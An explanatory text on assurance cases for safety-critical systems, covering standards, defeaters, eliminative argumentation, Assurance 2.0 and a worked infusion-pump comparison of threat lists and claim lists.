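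Other threat searches can become claims in a similar way. *Towards Safety Case Integration with Hazard Analysis for Medical Devices* maps the entries of a hazard table to parts of a safety argument. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Overview of the Tiered Safety Argument Patterns* includes patterns for arguing that software does not fail by omission, by commission (doing something it should not), by acting early or late, or by producing a wrong value. These patterns resemble HAZOP guide words rewritten as claims.

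Ahlbrecht and colleagues use software to generate the first version of the safety case from the STPA model. This saves work and keeps the two consistent when the design changes. But the generated version can contain only what the team found. If the farmer is left out of the control structure, he will be missing from the safety case too, unless someone asks separately what else must be true for the crossing to be safe.

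### Standards that combine the lists

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, have detailed rules for linking the two lists. In the 2022 edition, a developer normally starts with a problem definition, which contains the threats to the product, the policies it must enforce, and assumptions about its surroundings. The developer then writes security objectives for the product and for its surroundings, and traces the links in both directions. For the crossing's controller, the result might look like this:

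| Problem definition | Security objective |
|---|---|
| Threat: someone sends a false "line clear" message | The controller rejects messages that did not come from the sensor |
| Policy: the railway can trace every manual command to a person | The controller records who gave each command |
| Assumption: only railway staff can open the cabinet | The railway keeps the cabinet locked |
| Threat: someone floods the controller with messages | None |
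| None | The controller encrypts the camera pictures |

The last two rows would fail the evaluation because nothing in the design addresses the flood of messages, and the encryption does not address any listed problem. The developer may have added the encryption without a good reason, or to counter a threat they forgot to list. Tracing backwards from the objectives can therefore reveal a gap in the threat list.

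However, an omission shows up in the table only if it leaves a threat without a defence or a defence without a threat. If nobody thought of the flood of messages or of a defence against it, the table would look complete. The Common Criteria do not cover how the developer arrived at the problem definition. Evaluators also search the product itself for vulnerabilities, which may reveal attacks that the developer did not consider.

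UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, but it does not prescribe particular tests or pass marks. To help developers avoid omissions, it provides long lists of prompts on topics such as sensors, machine learning, other road users and maintenance. The third edition, from 2023, grades the prompts by how freely a developer can skip them. Some are mandatory, while a developer can skip others by giving a reason.

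The prompts let people learn from mistakes made on other projects. But, as with Fischhoff's fault trees, a developer who has worked through hundreds of prompts may assume that nothing is missing. UL 4600 partly addresses this risk by requiring developers to monitor measurements linked to safety case claims after the product enters service. If a measurement passes its threshold, the developer has to reconsider the claim, even if nobody predicted the cause.

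ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that road vehicles cause when nothing has broken, such as when a camera mistakes a white lorry for the sky. It divides driving scenarios into four groups by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The developer improves the design and tests it until the risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable. The developer also searches for unknown hazardous scenarios through simulation and road driving, and any that it finds move to the known group.

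Nobody can list the unknown hazardous scenarios, but a developer can set a target for the search, such as a distance to drive without finding a new one. The developer can then judge how complete the search is instead of assuming that it found everything. Testers still have to drive in realistic conditions, because a million kilometres in a sunny city reveal little about driving in snow. STPA can direct the search towards scenarios that are likely to be hazardous, and Ahlbrecht and colleagues note that the standard's appendix includes STPA.

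The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) applies a lighter version of the same idea to open-source software. Projects can earn a passing, silver or gold badge, mostly by certifying themselves. For silver, a project must publish an assurance case for its security requirements. The case must describe the threat model and the trust boundaries, which are the places where data passes between parts with different levels of trust. It must also argue that the developers followed secure design principles and countered common programming weaknesses. OpenSSF maintains these criteria online instead of issuing numbered editions like the three standards above. The criteria are short enough for a volunteer project to meet, but a sceptical reader may never check a self-certified case.

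### From safety to security

Security engineers have adopted the assurance case from safety engineering, but they cannot just replace the word "hazard" with "threat". In *Security Informed Safety*, Netkachova and Bloomfield describe safety as protecting the environment from the system, and security as protecting the system from the environment. When they examined safety cases with attackers in mind, they found that a significant portion of each case had to change.

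One change is that the case needs claims about where parts came from. A safety engineer may be satisfied that the crossing's controller passed its tests, but a security engineer also wants to know whether a supplier could have inserted a hidden command. Another change is that the case must consider whether an attacker could disable supposedly independent safeguards at once. In December 2015, attackers disconnected 30 substations in the Ukrainian power grid, cutting off 80,000 customers, and also flooded the phone systems with calls. An accident rarely disables power and phones together, but attackers can plan to do so.

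Attackers can exploit some safety measures. Many railway and power systems stop when something goes wrong. This usually prevents an accident, but it also lets an attacker stop the trains by causing only a minor fault. Similarly, if barriers fall whenever the power fails, an attacker can close the road by cutting the power. Netkachova and Bloomfield conclude that the assurance case must also cover how the system recovers.

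The threat model becomes a set of claims. Engineers cannot launch every attack on a working power grid, so they may test a computer model of it against simulated attackers. They then have to show in the case that the model resembles the grid and that the simulated attacks represent what real attackers could do. The claim about attackers needs regular review, because tools that only a government can afford today may be cheap in ten years. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) observes that much of the guidance on safety cases has concentrated on the design stage, which is a serious limitation when the threat changes after deployment.

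Entries on a threat list need evidence too. In 2013, the security researcher Hugo Teso used a flight simulator to demonstrate what he described as a way to hijack an aircraft with an Android phone. Netkachova and Bloomfield say a proper analysis would show the simulation to be unrealistic and the attack impossible on certified aircraft systems. Their article does not include that analysis, so readers have little basis for judging the threat or the rebuttal. In an assurance case, both sides would at least have to state their assumptions about the aircraft.

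Some industries now require security assurance cases. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023) reports that the road vehicle standard ISO/SAE 21434 requires one, but that existing methods for writing them did not meet the industry's needs. Mohamad's method, CASCADE, starts with the assets worth protecting. A "white-hat" part of the argument states the security goals for each asset, a "black-hat" part sets out how an attacker could defeat them, and a "resolver" part links the attacks to the response. Writing the goals first directs the search for threats, and the attacks then test whether the goals are realistic. As with eSTRIDE, though, if nobody lists an asset, the argument will include no goals or attacks for it.

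### Do assurance cases work?

Habli and colleagues concede that the evidence for safety cases is poor, but they think it very unlikely that safety cases have no effect. A safety case uses money that could have paid for other safety work, so one with no benefits would probably make a system less safe.

One proposed study would compare three ways of justifying the software on an aircraft: a safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log, and the records required by DO-178C. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to see how well the engineers understood the ways software could contribute to hazards. They would then count safety events caused by the software over five years of operation. Comparing the safety case with the hazard log would be especially useful, because it would test whether adding an explicit argument to a threat list makes any difference.

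The answer may depend on the system. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for conventional wheel-braking software but reduce accidents for software that steers an unmanned aircraft along a taxiway. This is plausible because engineers have decades of experience with brakes and know most of what can go wrong. But their proposal is still expensive, and serious software failures are so rare that five years might not be enough to detect a difference.

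Researchers have more often studied whether engineers can use a particular method. In *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (2011), Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues tried York's patterns in two real projects and assessed, among other things, whether the patterns revealed assurance deficits. Mohamad evaluated whether CASCADE was suitable and scalable at a vehicle manufacturer, then looked at how well it transferred to medical devices. In both cases, the researchers were assessing their own groups' methods. Hawkins has since proposed a process meant to counter confirmation bias and late, paper-only safety cases, but a trial would be needed to show whether it does.

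A smaller experiment could avoid waiting for accidents. Researchers could give several teams the same flawed design and the same number of hours, then ask half for a hazard list and half for a hazard list with a safety case. Because the flaws would be known in advance, the researchers could count how many each team missed, much as Scandariato and colleagues did for STRIDE. This would show whether writing the safety case helps people find hazards they would otherwise miss, though it would not measure the effect on accidents.

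## Searching for reasons why a claim could be false

Engineers can also search for threats to the argument in an assurance case. At the level crossing, they might ask how the claim "the sensor registers every train" could be false, or why they might be wrong to believe it. Each answer is a defeater, and the engineers deal with it much as they would a hazard, by showing that it does not apply or by changing something. The search can also reveal new hazards, because a train that the sensor misses is a danger at the crossing as well as a problem for the argument.

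### Three kinds of defeater

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) sorts defeaters by the part of the argument they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason the claim might not follow from the evidence, even though the evidence is good.

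An argument adapted from Toulmin illustrates rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeaters. It says that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. A rebutting defeater shows that the claim is false, for example because Harry has renounced his citizenship. An undermining defeater shows that the evidence is wrong, for example because he was born in London. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, for example because both his parents were foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda, so being born there did not make him British. Undermining and undercutting defeaters remove the reason for believing a claim without showing that it is false. Harry could still be British if he was born in London or had foreign parents, because people can become citizens in other ways.

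At the crossing, the evidence for the claim about the sensor might be a month in which its records matched the signalling log.

| Kind | What it attacks | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The sensor misses very light maintenance vehicles | Replace the sensor |
| Undermining | The evidence | The records came from a different crossing | Collect the right records |
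| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The month was July, but wet leaves on the rails can hide a train from the sensor | Compare the records again in autumn |

Sometimes a defeater turns out to be true. Goodenough et al. give the example of a system that occasionally fails at low temperatures. The engineers can either fix the system or narrow the claim to cover only use above freezing. Narrowing the claim takes less work, but the case then depends on nobody using the system below freezing.

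### An eliminative argument, step by step

Goodenough and his co-authors build whole arguments out of defeaters, a method called eliminative argumentation. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that people should establish a scientific theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. On this view, a successful test increases confidence only if it removes a particular doubt.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), work through an example about the keypad of a medical device:

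1. They start with a claim, that the markings on the keys are unambiguous.
2. They ask what would show that the claim is false. An expert might find an ambiguous marking, or users might press the wrong key because they misread one.
3. They offer evidence against each possibility. A design review found no ambiguous markings, and the logs of people using the keypad show no errors.
4. They look for reasons to doubt the evidence or what it implies, and find six.
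5. They eliminate as many of the six as they can, and count the result.

| Doubt | Kind | Eliminated? |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers examined a design that is not the current one | Undermining | Yes |
| The review process was poor | Undercutting | Yes |
| The logs are inaccurate | Undermining | Yes |
| There were too few trials to reveal every ambiguity | Undercutting | Yes |
| The users in the trials were not typical | Undercutting | No |
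| The conditions in the trials were not typical | Undercutting | No |

The six more specific doubts replace the two possibilities from step 2, and only the six count. Four of them have been eliminated, so Goodenough and his co-authors write their confidence in the claim as 4|6, read as "four out of six". The two remaining doubts can guide what to do next, such as testing the keypad with tired nurses on a night shift.

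They eliminated the doubt about the review process by claiming that it followed accepted practice, and stopped there because they considered that claim obvious enough. Someone else might want to know what accepted practice tends to miss, so where to stop is a matter of judgement.

The claim about markings is part of a larger argument that the keypad's design does not cause errors. That argument also covers people pressing two keys at once and a single press registering twice. The argument has an undercutting defeater, which is that the designers have not identified every relevant design error. This defeater restates the completeness claim as a doubt that stays visible until somebody deals with it.

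### Why "four out of six" is not a probability

Simplifying 4|6 to 2|3 would be a mistake, because 2|3 means that only one doubt is left instead of two. A value of 0|6 means that nobody has eliminated any of the six doubts. The claim may still be true, whereas a probability of zero would mean that it was certainly false.

Goodenough and colleagues show the difference with a program made of four blocks of code. They ask whether any block has an error that makes it fail every time it runs. Suppose one block in a thousand has such an error. Before any testing, the probability that the program has none is 0.999⁴, or about 99.6%. One test then runs three of the four blocks successfully, which raises the probability to 99.9%. Measured by the number of doubts eliminated, confidence rises from 0|4 to 3|4.

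Goodenough and colleagues think the count gives a better idea of what the test achieved. The count does show that nobody has tested the fourth block, but only the probability shows that this block is very unlikely to contain such an error.

The count also depends on how the author divides up the argument. There are two routes through the program's four blocks, and the test followed one of them. If the author lists a doubt for each route instead of each block, the same test gives 1|2. One doubt remains either way, so the argument with 3|4 is no stronger than the one with 1|2. Goodenough and colleagues warn against comparing different arguments by their scores.

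Goodenough and colleagues also acknowledge that the count gives a likely doubt the same weight as an unlikely one. An author could therefore inflate a score from 4|6 to 14|16 by adding ten trivial doubts and dismissing them all. And if a reviewer finds a serious new doubt about a claim that stood at 6|6, the score falls to 6|7 even though everyone now understands the system better. The researchers say they are mainly interested in the doubts that remain, which is a sensible way to read the score. But even 6|6, which they would call total confidence, covers only the doubts that somebody has identified.

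If people need a probability, Goodenough and colleagues put it in the claim. An engineer might claim that a system fails less often than a given rate, and eliminate a doubt about this with 15,000 successful tests. Another 15,000 successes would not change the number of eliminated doubts, but by the 3/n rule they would halve the upper limit on the probability of failure, from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000.

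### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby use defeaters differently in Assurance 2.0, their method for writing and assessing assurance cases. Engineers first write a positive argument that the system is safe, then use defeaters to record and settle doubts about that argument.

A doubt can start out vague. A reviewer at the crossing might attach a note to the step from the three claims to "no train hits a vehicle", reading "I think something is missing here". After looking at a map, the reviewer can replace this with a definite defeater, that a farm track joins the road between the barrier and the rails. There are then three ways to settle it:

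- If the track does not exist, the engineers refute the defeater and the original argument stands.
- If the track exists, they change the crossing, the argument or both, for example by fencing off the track and adding a claim about the fence.
- If the track exists but the risk from it is small enough, they can accept it and record why.

The software that Bloomfield and Rushby helped develop for Assurance 2.0 marks a claim as unsupported while a doubt about it is open, along with every higher claim that depends on it. A single open doubt at the bottom of the argument can therefore stop the top claim from counting as established.

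Engineers can keep a refuted defeater in the case as a comment, together with the argument that refuted it. The defeater no longer affects the conclusion, but a later reviewer with the same doubt can see that somebody has already checked it. Some people think reviewers should judge the finished argument without seeing the debate behind it. Bloomfield et al. quote their colleague Shankar as saying that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". Their software can hide the defeaters for readers who agree with him.

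The engineers search until they reach what Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasibility, which means they have addressed every doubt they know of and are confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision to use the system. They can leave some doubts unresolved if they have examined them and accepted the risk. They also have to consider small risks together, because ten of the same kind might be acceptable when a hundred are not.

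Bloomfield and Rushby write that a case is no longer indefeasible if there may be doubts that nobody knows about. No case for a real system could literally meet this standard, and they accept elsewhere that a hazard analysis can never be perfect. In practice, indefeasibility is a judgement that the search for doubts has been good enough. Goodenough and colleagues make a similar judgement when they stop refining doubts, although Bloomfield and Rushby make it about the whole case.

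The two methods also treat evidence differently. In Assurance 2.0, evidence does not need to remove a listed doubt, but it should be much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure of this, which engineers can use informally or with numbers, is

support = log [P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)].

A result near zero means that the evidence hardly helps to decide. Suppose 2,000 trains pass the crossing in the month when the sensor's records match the log. A faulty sensor that misses 1 train in 1,000 would have only a 14% chance of getting through the month without a miss. A perfect sensor would always do so, so the evidence is about seven times as likely if the sensor is perfect. But a faulty sensor that misses 1 train in 100,000 would get through the month without a miss 98% of the time, and the records would be almost no evidence against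 that fault.

### Exact and exploratory defeaters

Most defeaters in Assurance 2.0 are exploratory, meaning they raise a concern without negating the claim. An exact defeater is the claim's negation, such as "the sensor misses some trains". It becomes a step in the main argument, so settling it also settles the claim.

| Result of the investigation | Claim with an exploratory defeater | Claim with an exact defeater |
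|---|---|---|
| The defeater is true | Unsupported | False |
| The defeater is false | Judged on its original support | True |
| Nobody has settled it | Unsupported | Unsupported |

If an exploratory defeater is true, the claim is unsupported but not necessarily false. For example, the farm track may exist, but behind a locked gate that no tractor has gone through for years.

An exact defeater is useful when engineers can't find a good argument for a claim, because trying to prove the opposite may help them see why. But answering "the sensor registers every train" with "it does not", and then answering that with "yes, it does", only leads back to the original claim and achieves nothing, as Bloomfield and colleagues point out. The engineers have to bring in new reasons or evidence.

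Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, think the two types differ only in where they enter the argument. In their method, a claim is uncertain unless there is strong knowledge that it is true or false. A claim takes its value from the statements that support it if the justification for the step from them to the claim is true. If the justification is false or uncertain, nobody knows whether the step holds, so the claim is uncertain whatever its support.

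Hafver and colleagues give the example of software that looks for cracks in photographs. It found cracks in a set of test images about as well as experts did. But experts might find more cracks when they inspect a structure in person. Nobody knew whether they would, so it was uncertain whether the software could match a physical inspection. A score of five doubts resolved out of six might have hidden how much depended on that one question. Hafver and colleagues had not tried the method on real cases.

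### Where the two schools disagree

In ordinary logic, refuting "the crossing is unsafe" proves that the crossing is safe. Users of the Assurance 2.0 software can therefore write an eliminative argument by placing an exact defeater (the negation of a claim) near the top of the case and refuting it. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby accept that this can help people who have become complacent, but they still prefer to argue for the positive claim.

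Bloomfield and Rushby explain the preference by comparing it with a dispute in mathematics. Some mathematicians do not accept that refuting "there is no solution" proves that a solution exists, and want someone to construct one. Similarly, a positive safety argument has to include the reason the system is safe. At the crossing, the reason is that barriers close the road before each train arrives. Someone could refute many doubts about the crossing without ever giving that reason.

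This is a good reason to write the positive argument first, but doing so does not solve the problem of unlisted hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that most assurance cases include a step that deals with hazards one by one. Nobody can be sure of having found every hazard, so this step shows only that the engineers know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore call their preference for positive arguments informal.

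A deeper disagreement is about exceptions. Goodenough and colleagues treat every step in an argument as having the form "if the evidence holds, then usually the claim does too, unless…", followed by a list of exceptions that nobody can finish. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to assert that the claims in each step are enough to establish its conclusion, and to treat any exception as a flaw to repair or a risk to accept. An eliminative case can stay at 4|6 indefinitely, with four of its six doubts eliminated and two still open, but under Assurance 2.0 it would be incomplete until somebody settled or accepted the remaining two.

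Users of eliminative argumentation have since moved closer to the positive form. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) note that the original method did not let an author support a claim with smaller claims. They allow this because they found it useful in practice.

### Risk cases

Haddon-Cave proposed the name "risk case" for a safety case that starts from danger. People now also use the term for an argument that a system is unsafe, which is closer to what Leveson wanted. Someone writing this second kind of risk case tries to make at least one reason for doubt convincing, whereas someone writing an eliminative argument tries to refute each one.

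Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that industry authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence, reviewed risk cases and rejected them. They say this while criticizing a paper on advanced AI that suggested reviewers consider risk cases alongside safety cases. They object that the paper gave the idea little space and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not complement them. They do not give the Ministry's reasons in that criticism.

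If a regulator approved every system that nobody could show to be dangerous, a developer could benefit from having critics with little time or access. The crossing would pass if its critics never found the farm track. This is a good argument against using risk cases alone, but not against using them alongside safety cases, because the developer would still have to show that the crossing was safe and a separate team would have a reason to look for the track. The Ministry's decision was about replacing safety cases, so it is weak evidence about the value of adding a risk case.

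### Experience with defeaters

Bloomfield and colleagues cite reports that eliminative arguments have been used successfully for real systems, including one by Diemert and Joyce in 2020 and another on the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. But the reports come from people who used the method, and a report of success does not mean anyone compared it with another method.

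The 2023 paper by Diemert, Goodenough, Joyce and Weinstock draws on a safety case for Canada's air traffic control system. Controllers give each aircraft a code so that their software can identify it. If two aircraft in the same airspace have the same code, the software could show one aircraft's altitude next to the other aircraft. The claim is that any duplication of codes ends within a set time. One reason to doubt this claim is that an aircraft may arrive from another airspace with a code already in use in the airspace it enters.

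The answer to this doubt is that the system detects duplicate codes and controllers then resolve them. The evidence for detection comes from software tests, simulations and records of past operations, but the simulations might not cover enough situations. The engineers could address that doubt by showing that the simulations were based on real operations and covered the known dangerous scenarios. In the example, they can show only that the simulations were based on real operations, so Diemert and colleagues rate their confidence in the simulations' coverage as low. They therefore can't be highly confident that the system detects duplicate codes in time.

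Engineers can therefore use the argument to see which evidence to collect next and how much it would help. Diemert and colleagues call this incremental assurance and use it to plan for evidence that will arrive after a system enters service. However, they chose the confidence levels by judgement, and the example is an illustration with no measured results. Critical Systems Labs, where Diemert and Joyce work, helped fund the research.

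Jarzębowicz and Wardziński's search for doubts in a draft safety case comes closest to measuring how many flaws this method misses. The search found many doubts, but the number it missed is unknown because there is no count of the flaws in the draft.

### Doubts from language models

People are good at defending arguments they have written, so some researchers have asked language models to look for defeaters instead. *SmartGSN* (2024), which describes a tool for managing assurance cases, lists three groups working on this. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) tried their method on two systems and report that the models found both known defeaters and feasible ones that nobody had foreseen. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) is about the same task.

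A model that repeats an expert's list saves time, but the unforeseen defeaters are the more interesting result because they may reveal something the expert would have missed. Gohar and Lutz describe their results as initial, and two systems are too few to show how often models find such defeaters. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4 Turbo, so tests from 2024 are a poor guide to what language models can do now.

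A language model can produce a hundred plausible doubts in a minute, but people still have to investigate them. In Assurance 2.0, each open doubt leaves a claim unsupported, so a careless user could stall a project. In an eliminative argument, a hundred trivial doubts would inflate the score because they are easy to dismiss. Researchers could measure the work of checking doubts by planting known flaws in an assurance case, like those in the vulnerable test applications used for threat lists, and recording how long people take to tell real flaws from false alarms.

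Bloomfield and Rushby are exploring a more limited kind of automation. If an author writes that one document "refines" another, their software could recognise the word and suggest defeaters based on common ways of misusing it. This would find fewer new doubts than a language model might, but reviewers would know which mistakes the software checked for.

### Doubts that nobody lists

The main objection to all of these methods is that a list of defeaters can be incomplete, just as a threat list can. Diemert and colleagues accept that listing defeaters only changes what a reviewer has to ask, from whether the smaller claims fully support the larger one to whether the author has identified every defeater. The author can point to experienced people and a systematic method as evidence that the list is complete, but someone can doubt that evidence too, and so on without end.

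Goodenough and colleagues agree that the doubts never run out, and say most people find this disturbing at first. They answer that every safety case has this problem. At some point, the people in charge decide they have dealt with enough doubts, and a list of defeaters lets others see and question that decision. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks other methods avoid the problem, but it does not make the list more complete.

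Searching for reasons why a claim could be false is narrower than listing threats. A list of what could go wrong at a level crossing has to cover weather, drivers, farmers, software and lorries. If the claim is that the crossing's sensor detects every train, and the evidence is a month of sensor records that match the train log, the search only has to cover how the sensor could still miss a train. A signalling engineer may know most of the answers, including wet leaves on the rails.

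For some claims, the list of reasons can be complete. In the program with four blocks, errors by definition make a block fail every time it runs. If every block has run successfully, then no block contains such an error, and there is no other reason to doubt that step.

However, the next step is to conclude that the whole program is free of these errors because none of its blocks has one. That conclusion holds only if somebody has identified all the blocks. It is easier to check that a list of blocks is complete than a list of errors, because software can produce the list of blocks automatically. No software can list all the ways a vehicle might reach a level crossing. The step from the claims to "no train hits a vehicle" therefore needs the most imagination, because the search there is almost as wide as the original search for threats.

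Nobody seems to have measured how much more complete the narrower search is. The closest evidence comes from Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers, who listed 10 and 8 fallacies in the study of European airspace, with 4 in common. The calculation for overlapping hazard searches gives an estimated total of 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20. The reviewers found 14 between them, so this rough estimate suggests that two trained readers missed about six, even though they were looking only for errors in a written argument.

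## What using both methods adds: a drug infusion pump as an example

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's bloodstream at a controlled rate. In a hospital, a nurse hangs a bag of the drug beside the bed, runs a tube through the pump to the patient, and enters the rate and the volume. Many pumps have a file of dose limits for each drug, called a drug library, and warn the nurse if a setting is outside the limits. Some can read barcodes on the bag and on the patient's wristband. A battery keeps the pump running while the patient walks to the bathroom.

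Between 2005 and 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. About 1% of the reports involved a death and 34% a serious injury, although a report does not establish that the pump was the cause. FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) recommends but does not require that manufacturers submit a safety assurance case when they want to sell a new or modified pump.

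FDA also gives dozens of examples of hazards and their causes, and tells manufacturers to look for others. *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* (Weinstock and Goodenough, 2009) presents part of an assurance case for an imaginary pump. It concentrates on how a nurse programs the pump and leaves most of the argument about malfunctions for later.

### Comparing the two lists

Engineers can check a threat list against a claim list in four steps:

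1. They write the two lists separately.
2. For each threat, they look for a claim that it would make false. If there is none, a claim is missing.
3. For each claim, they look for a threat that would make it false. If there is none, the claim may be an assumption that nobody has examined.
4. They add what they found to both lists and compare them again.

The table below does this for eight threats adapted from FDA's examples and eight claims adapted from Weinstock and Goodenough. Lists this short are bound to have gaps, so the gaps are not mistakes in either source.

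| Threat | Claim it would make false |
|---|---|
| The nurse presses the wrong key, or one press registers twice | The settings are the ones the nurse meant to enter |
| The nurse misreads the drug's concentration and enters the wrong figure | The settings match the prescription |
| The battery runs out before anyone plugs the pump in | The low-battery alarm gives staff enough time to reach the pump |
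| Background noise hides an alarm | Staff can hear and recognise the alarms |
| Somebody loads the wrong drug library | The pump has correct information about the drug |
| Staff bypass the dose limits because the limits do not suit the treatment | The settings suit the patient and the drug |
| The pump is much higher than the patient, and the drug flows in by gravity | None |
| The drug sticks to the tubing, so the patient gets less of it | None |
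| None | The wristband has the right barcode |
| None | Staff log every programming error they discover |

### Missing claims

A pump placed too high could let the drug flow into the patient far too fast, even if the nurse entered every setting correctly. All eight claims would still be true, so the claim list has an inference gap. The missing claim is that the drug never flows faster than the pump's setting. Engineers could support this claim by raising the pump to the top of its stand and checking that a clamp or valve stops the flow.

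The new claim covers more than the threat that led to it. When the engineers ask what else could make it false, they may think of a crack in the tubing that lets in air, which is another cause of gravity flow in FDA's examples. They would then add the crack to the threat list.

The threat that the drug sticks to the tubing shows that a different claim is missing, that the drug reaches the patient at full strength. FDA's examples include another threat to this claim, that the drug gets too warm. Someone who thinks of a pump as a machine for moving liquid could easily overlook both threats.

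### Unexamined assumptions

None of the listed threats would cause a patient to wear a wristband with the wrong barcode. A clerk might confuse two patients with the same surname, or a nurse might put a child's wristband on an adult. The pump would then read the wrong patient's details and could check the dose against the wrong limits. FDA's definition of a delivery error includes giving a drug to the wrong patient, but its examples of causes don't include a wrong wristband. Once the engineers notice this gap, they can have the pump display the patient's name and ask the nurse to confirm it.

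The claim about the error log matters because Weinstock and Goodenough use the log as evidence that programming errors are rare. Nurses may be too busy to record an error they have already corrected, or may worry about being blamed. If they record only one error in ten, a rate of 2 per 1,000 in the log means a true rate of 2 per 100. A missing log entry makes the pump look safer than it is but doesn't hurt anyone directly, so a person listing ways to hurt a patient is unlikely to think of it.

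A claim can also have good evidence while the threat behind it gets little attention. In Weinstock and Goodenough's example, the low-battery alarm must start between 10 and 15 minutes before the battery runs out. A manufacturer could test this with old and new batteries, under light and heavy loads, and find that the alarm always starts on time. But ten minutes may be too short for a nurse busy with another patient, and staff may ignore an alarm that starts too early.

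Somebody presumably considered the danger of a dead battery before writing the requirement. But if the assurance case includes only the requirement, a reviewer cannot tell whether ten minutes is the right figure. Weinstock and Goodenough therefore put the hazard above the requirement in the argument. They consider arguing from requirements and arguing from hazards compatible and both useful.

### A mistake that neither list reveals

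Weinstock and Goodenough mention a doctor who mistakenly prescribes amoxicillin, an antibiotic, instead of acenocoumarol, which prevents blood clots. The nurse enters the prescription correctly, and the dose is within the limits for amoxicillin. The patient gets the wrong drug even though all eight claims are true and none of the eight threats has happened.

Comparing the lists would not reveal this, because both take the prescription as given. Weinstock and Goodenough knew about the problem and wrote down the assumption that there are some hazards the pump cannot prevent. A team that had not thought of the problem would not see an empty row for it in the table. They would need to ask someone outside the team, such as a pharmacist who corrects prescriptions every day.

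### The argument for using both

The case for writing and comparing both lists rests on three premises:

1. Threat lists and claim lists leave out different things.
2. Someone with one list can often see what is missing from the other.
3. The extra work costs less than the harm it prevents.

Indirect evidence supports the first premise. A component-by-component search can miss a power supply that several safeguards share, and a list of claims can miss a farm track that joins a railway crossing inside the barriers. But different people also miss different things when they use the same method. Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers, for example, had few findings in common when they looked for fallacies in the same aircraft safety case. Some or all of the benefit of a second list could therefore come from having a second person look.

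An experiment could separate the two effects, though nobody seems to have run one. Researchers could plant known flaws in a pump's design and recruit pairs of engineers who work alone and then combine their results. In some pairs both engineers would list threats, in others both would list claims, and in the rest one would list threats and the other claims. If the mixed pairs found the most flaws, that would be good evidence for the first premise.

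The second premise is true of the gravity flow and the wristband but false of the prescription. Bandur, Lawford and colleagues give another example that supports the premise in *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*. They took an assurance case for a disposable coffee cup, which they had written with accidents in mind, and asked how someone could deliberately make each of its claims and assumptions false.

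One assumption was that the cup contained no toxic material. This was reasonable for an ordinary factory but not if someone wanted to poison customers. The case also relied on safe storage, with weekly checks for damage. Bandur and colleagues added claims that the company restricts access to the store, vets the people who can enter it, and protects the packages from tampering. They then noticed that the safety argument was about the cups, while security depended on the packages they came in.

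In this example, the researchers used a list of claims to find threats that the original search had left out. However, they were examining their own safety case and already knew they wanted to find malicious acts. They did not count how many such acts they missed, and they left a comparison with conventional security analysis for later work.

Whether the third premise is true depends on the system. Suppose the full lists for a pump have 500 items in total, and an engineer needs five minutes to look for a match for each. The comparison takes about 42 hours, and writing the second list probably takes much longer. If the whole exercise costs £50,000, it pays for itself when it has more than a 1% chance of preventing a £5 million recall, even without counting injuries. These figures are invented, but the effort is probably worthwhile for a hospital pump and probably not for a bedside lamp.

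Some manufacturers had reported pump problems with an unknown cause, and FDA found that many of these came from design errors the manufacturers could have corrected during development. Adding a missing valve to a drawing costs much less than adding it to pumps already in thousands of hospitals. FDA therefore recommends developing the assurance case alongside the pump.

### Estimating what both searches missed

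The calculation for two overlapping hazard searches, known as capture-recapture, can also give a rough idea of how much a second list adds.

Suppose a threat search finds 20 problems with a pump, a claims search finds 15, and 6 problems are common to both. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of

20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50.

The two searches found 29 different problems out of an estimated 50, so about 21 remain undiscovered. The threat search alone found 40% of the total, and adding the claims search raised this to 58%.

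The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. With 5 problems in common it would be 60, and with 7 it would be about 43. Someone also has to decide which problems are the same. For example, "background noise hides an alarm" and "staff do not recognise the alarm" might count as one problem or two.

A more serious difficulty is that some problems are easier to find than others, and which ones are easy may depend on the method. The table shows average results for two invented cases.

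| Invented case | Problems found by each search | Problems in common | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 obvious problems and 80 obscure ones | 18 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 20 problems that suit a threat search and 20 that suit a claims search | 20 | 6.4 | 62 | 40 |

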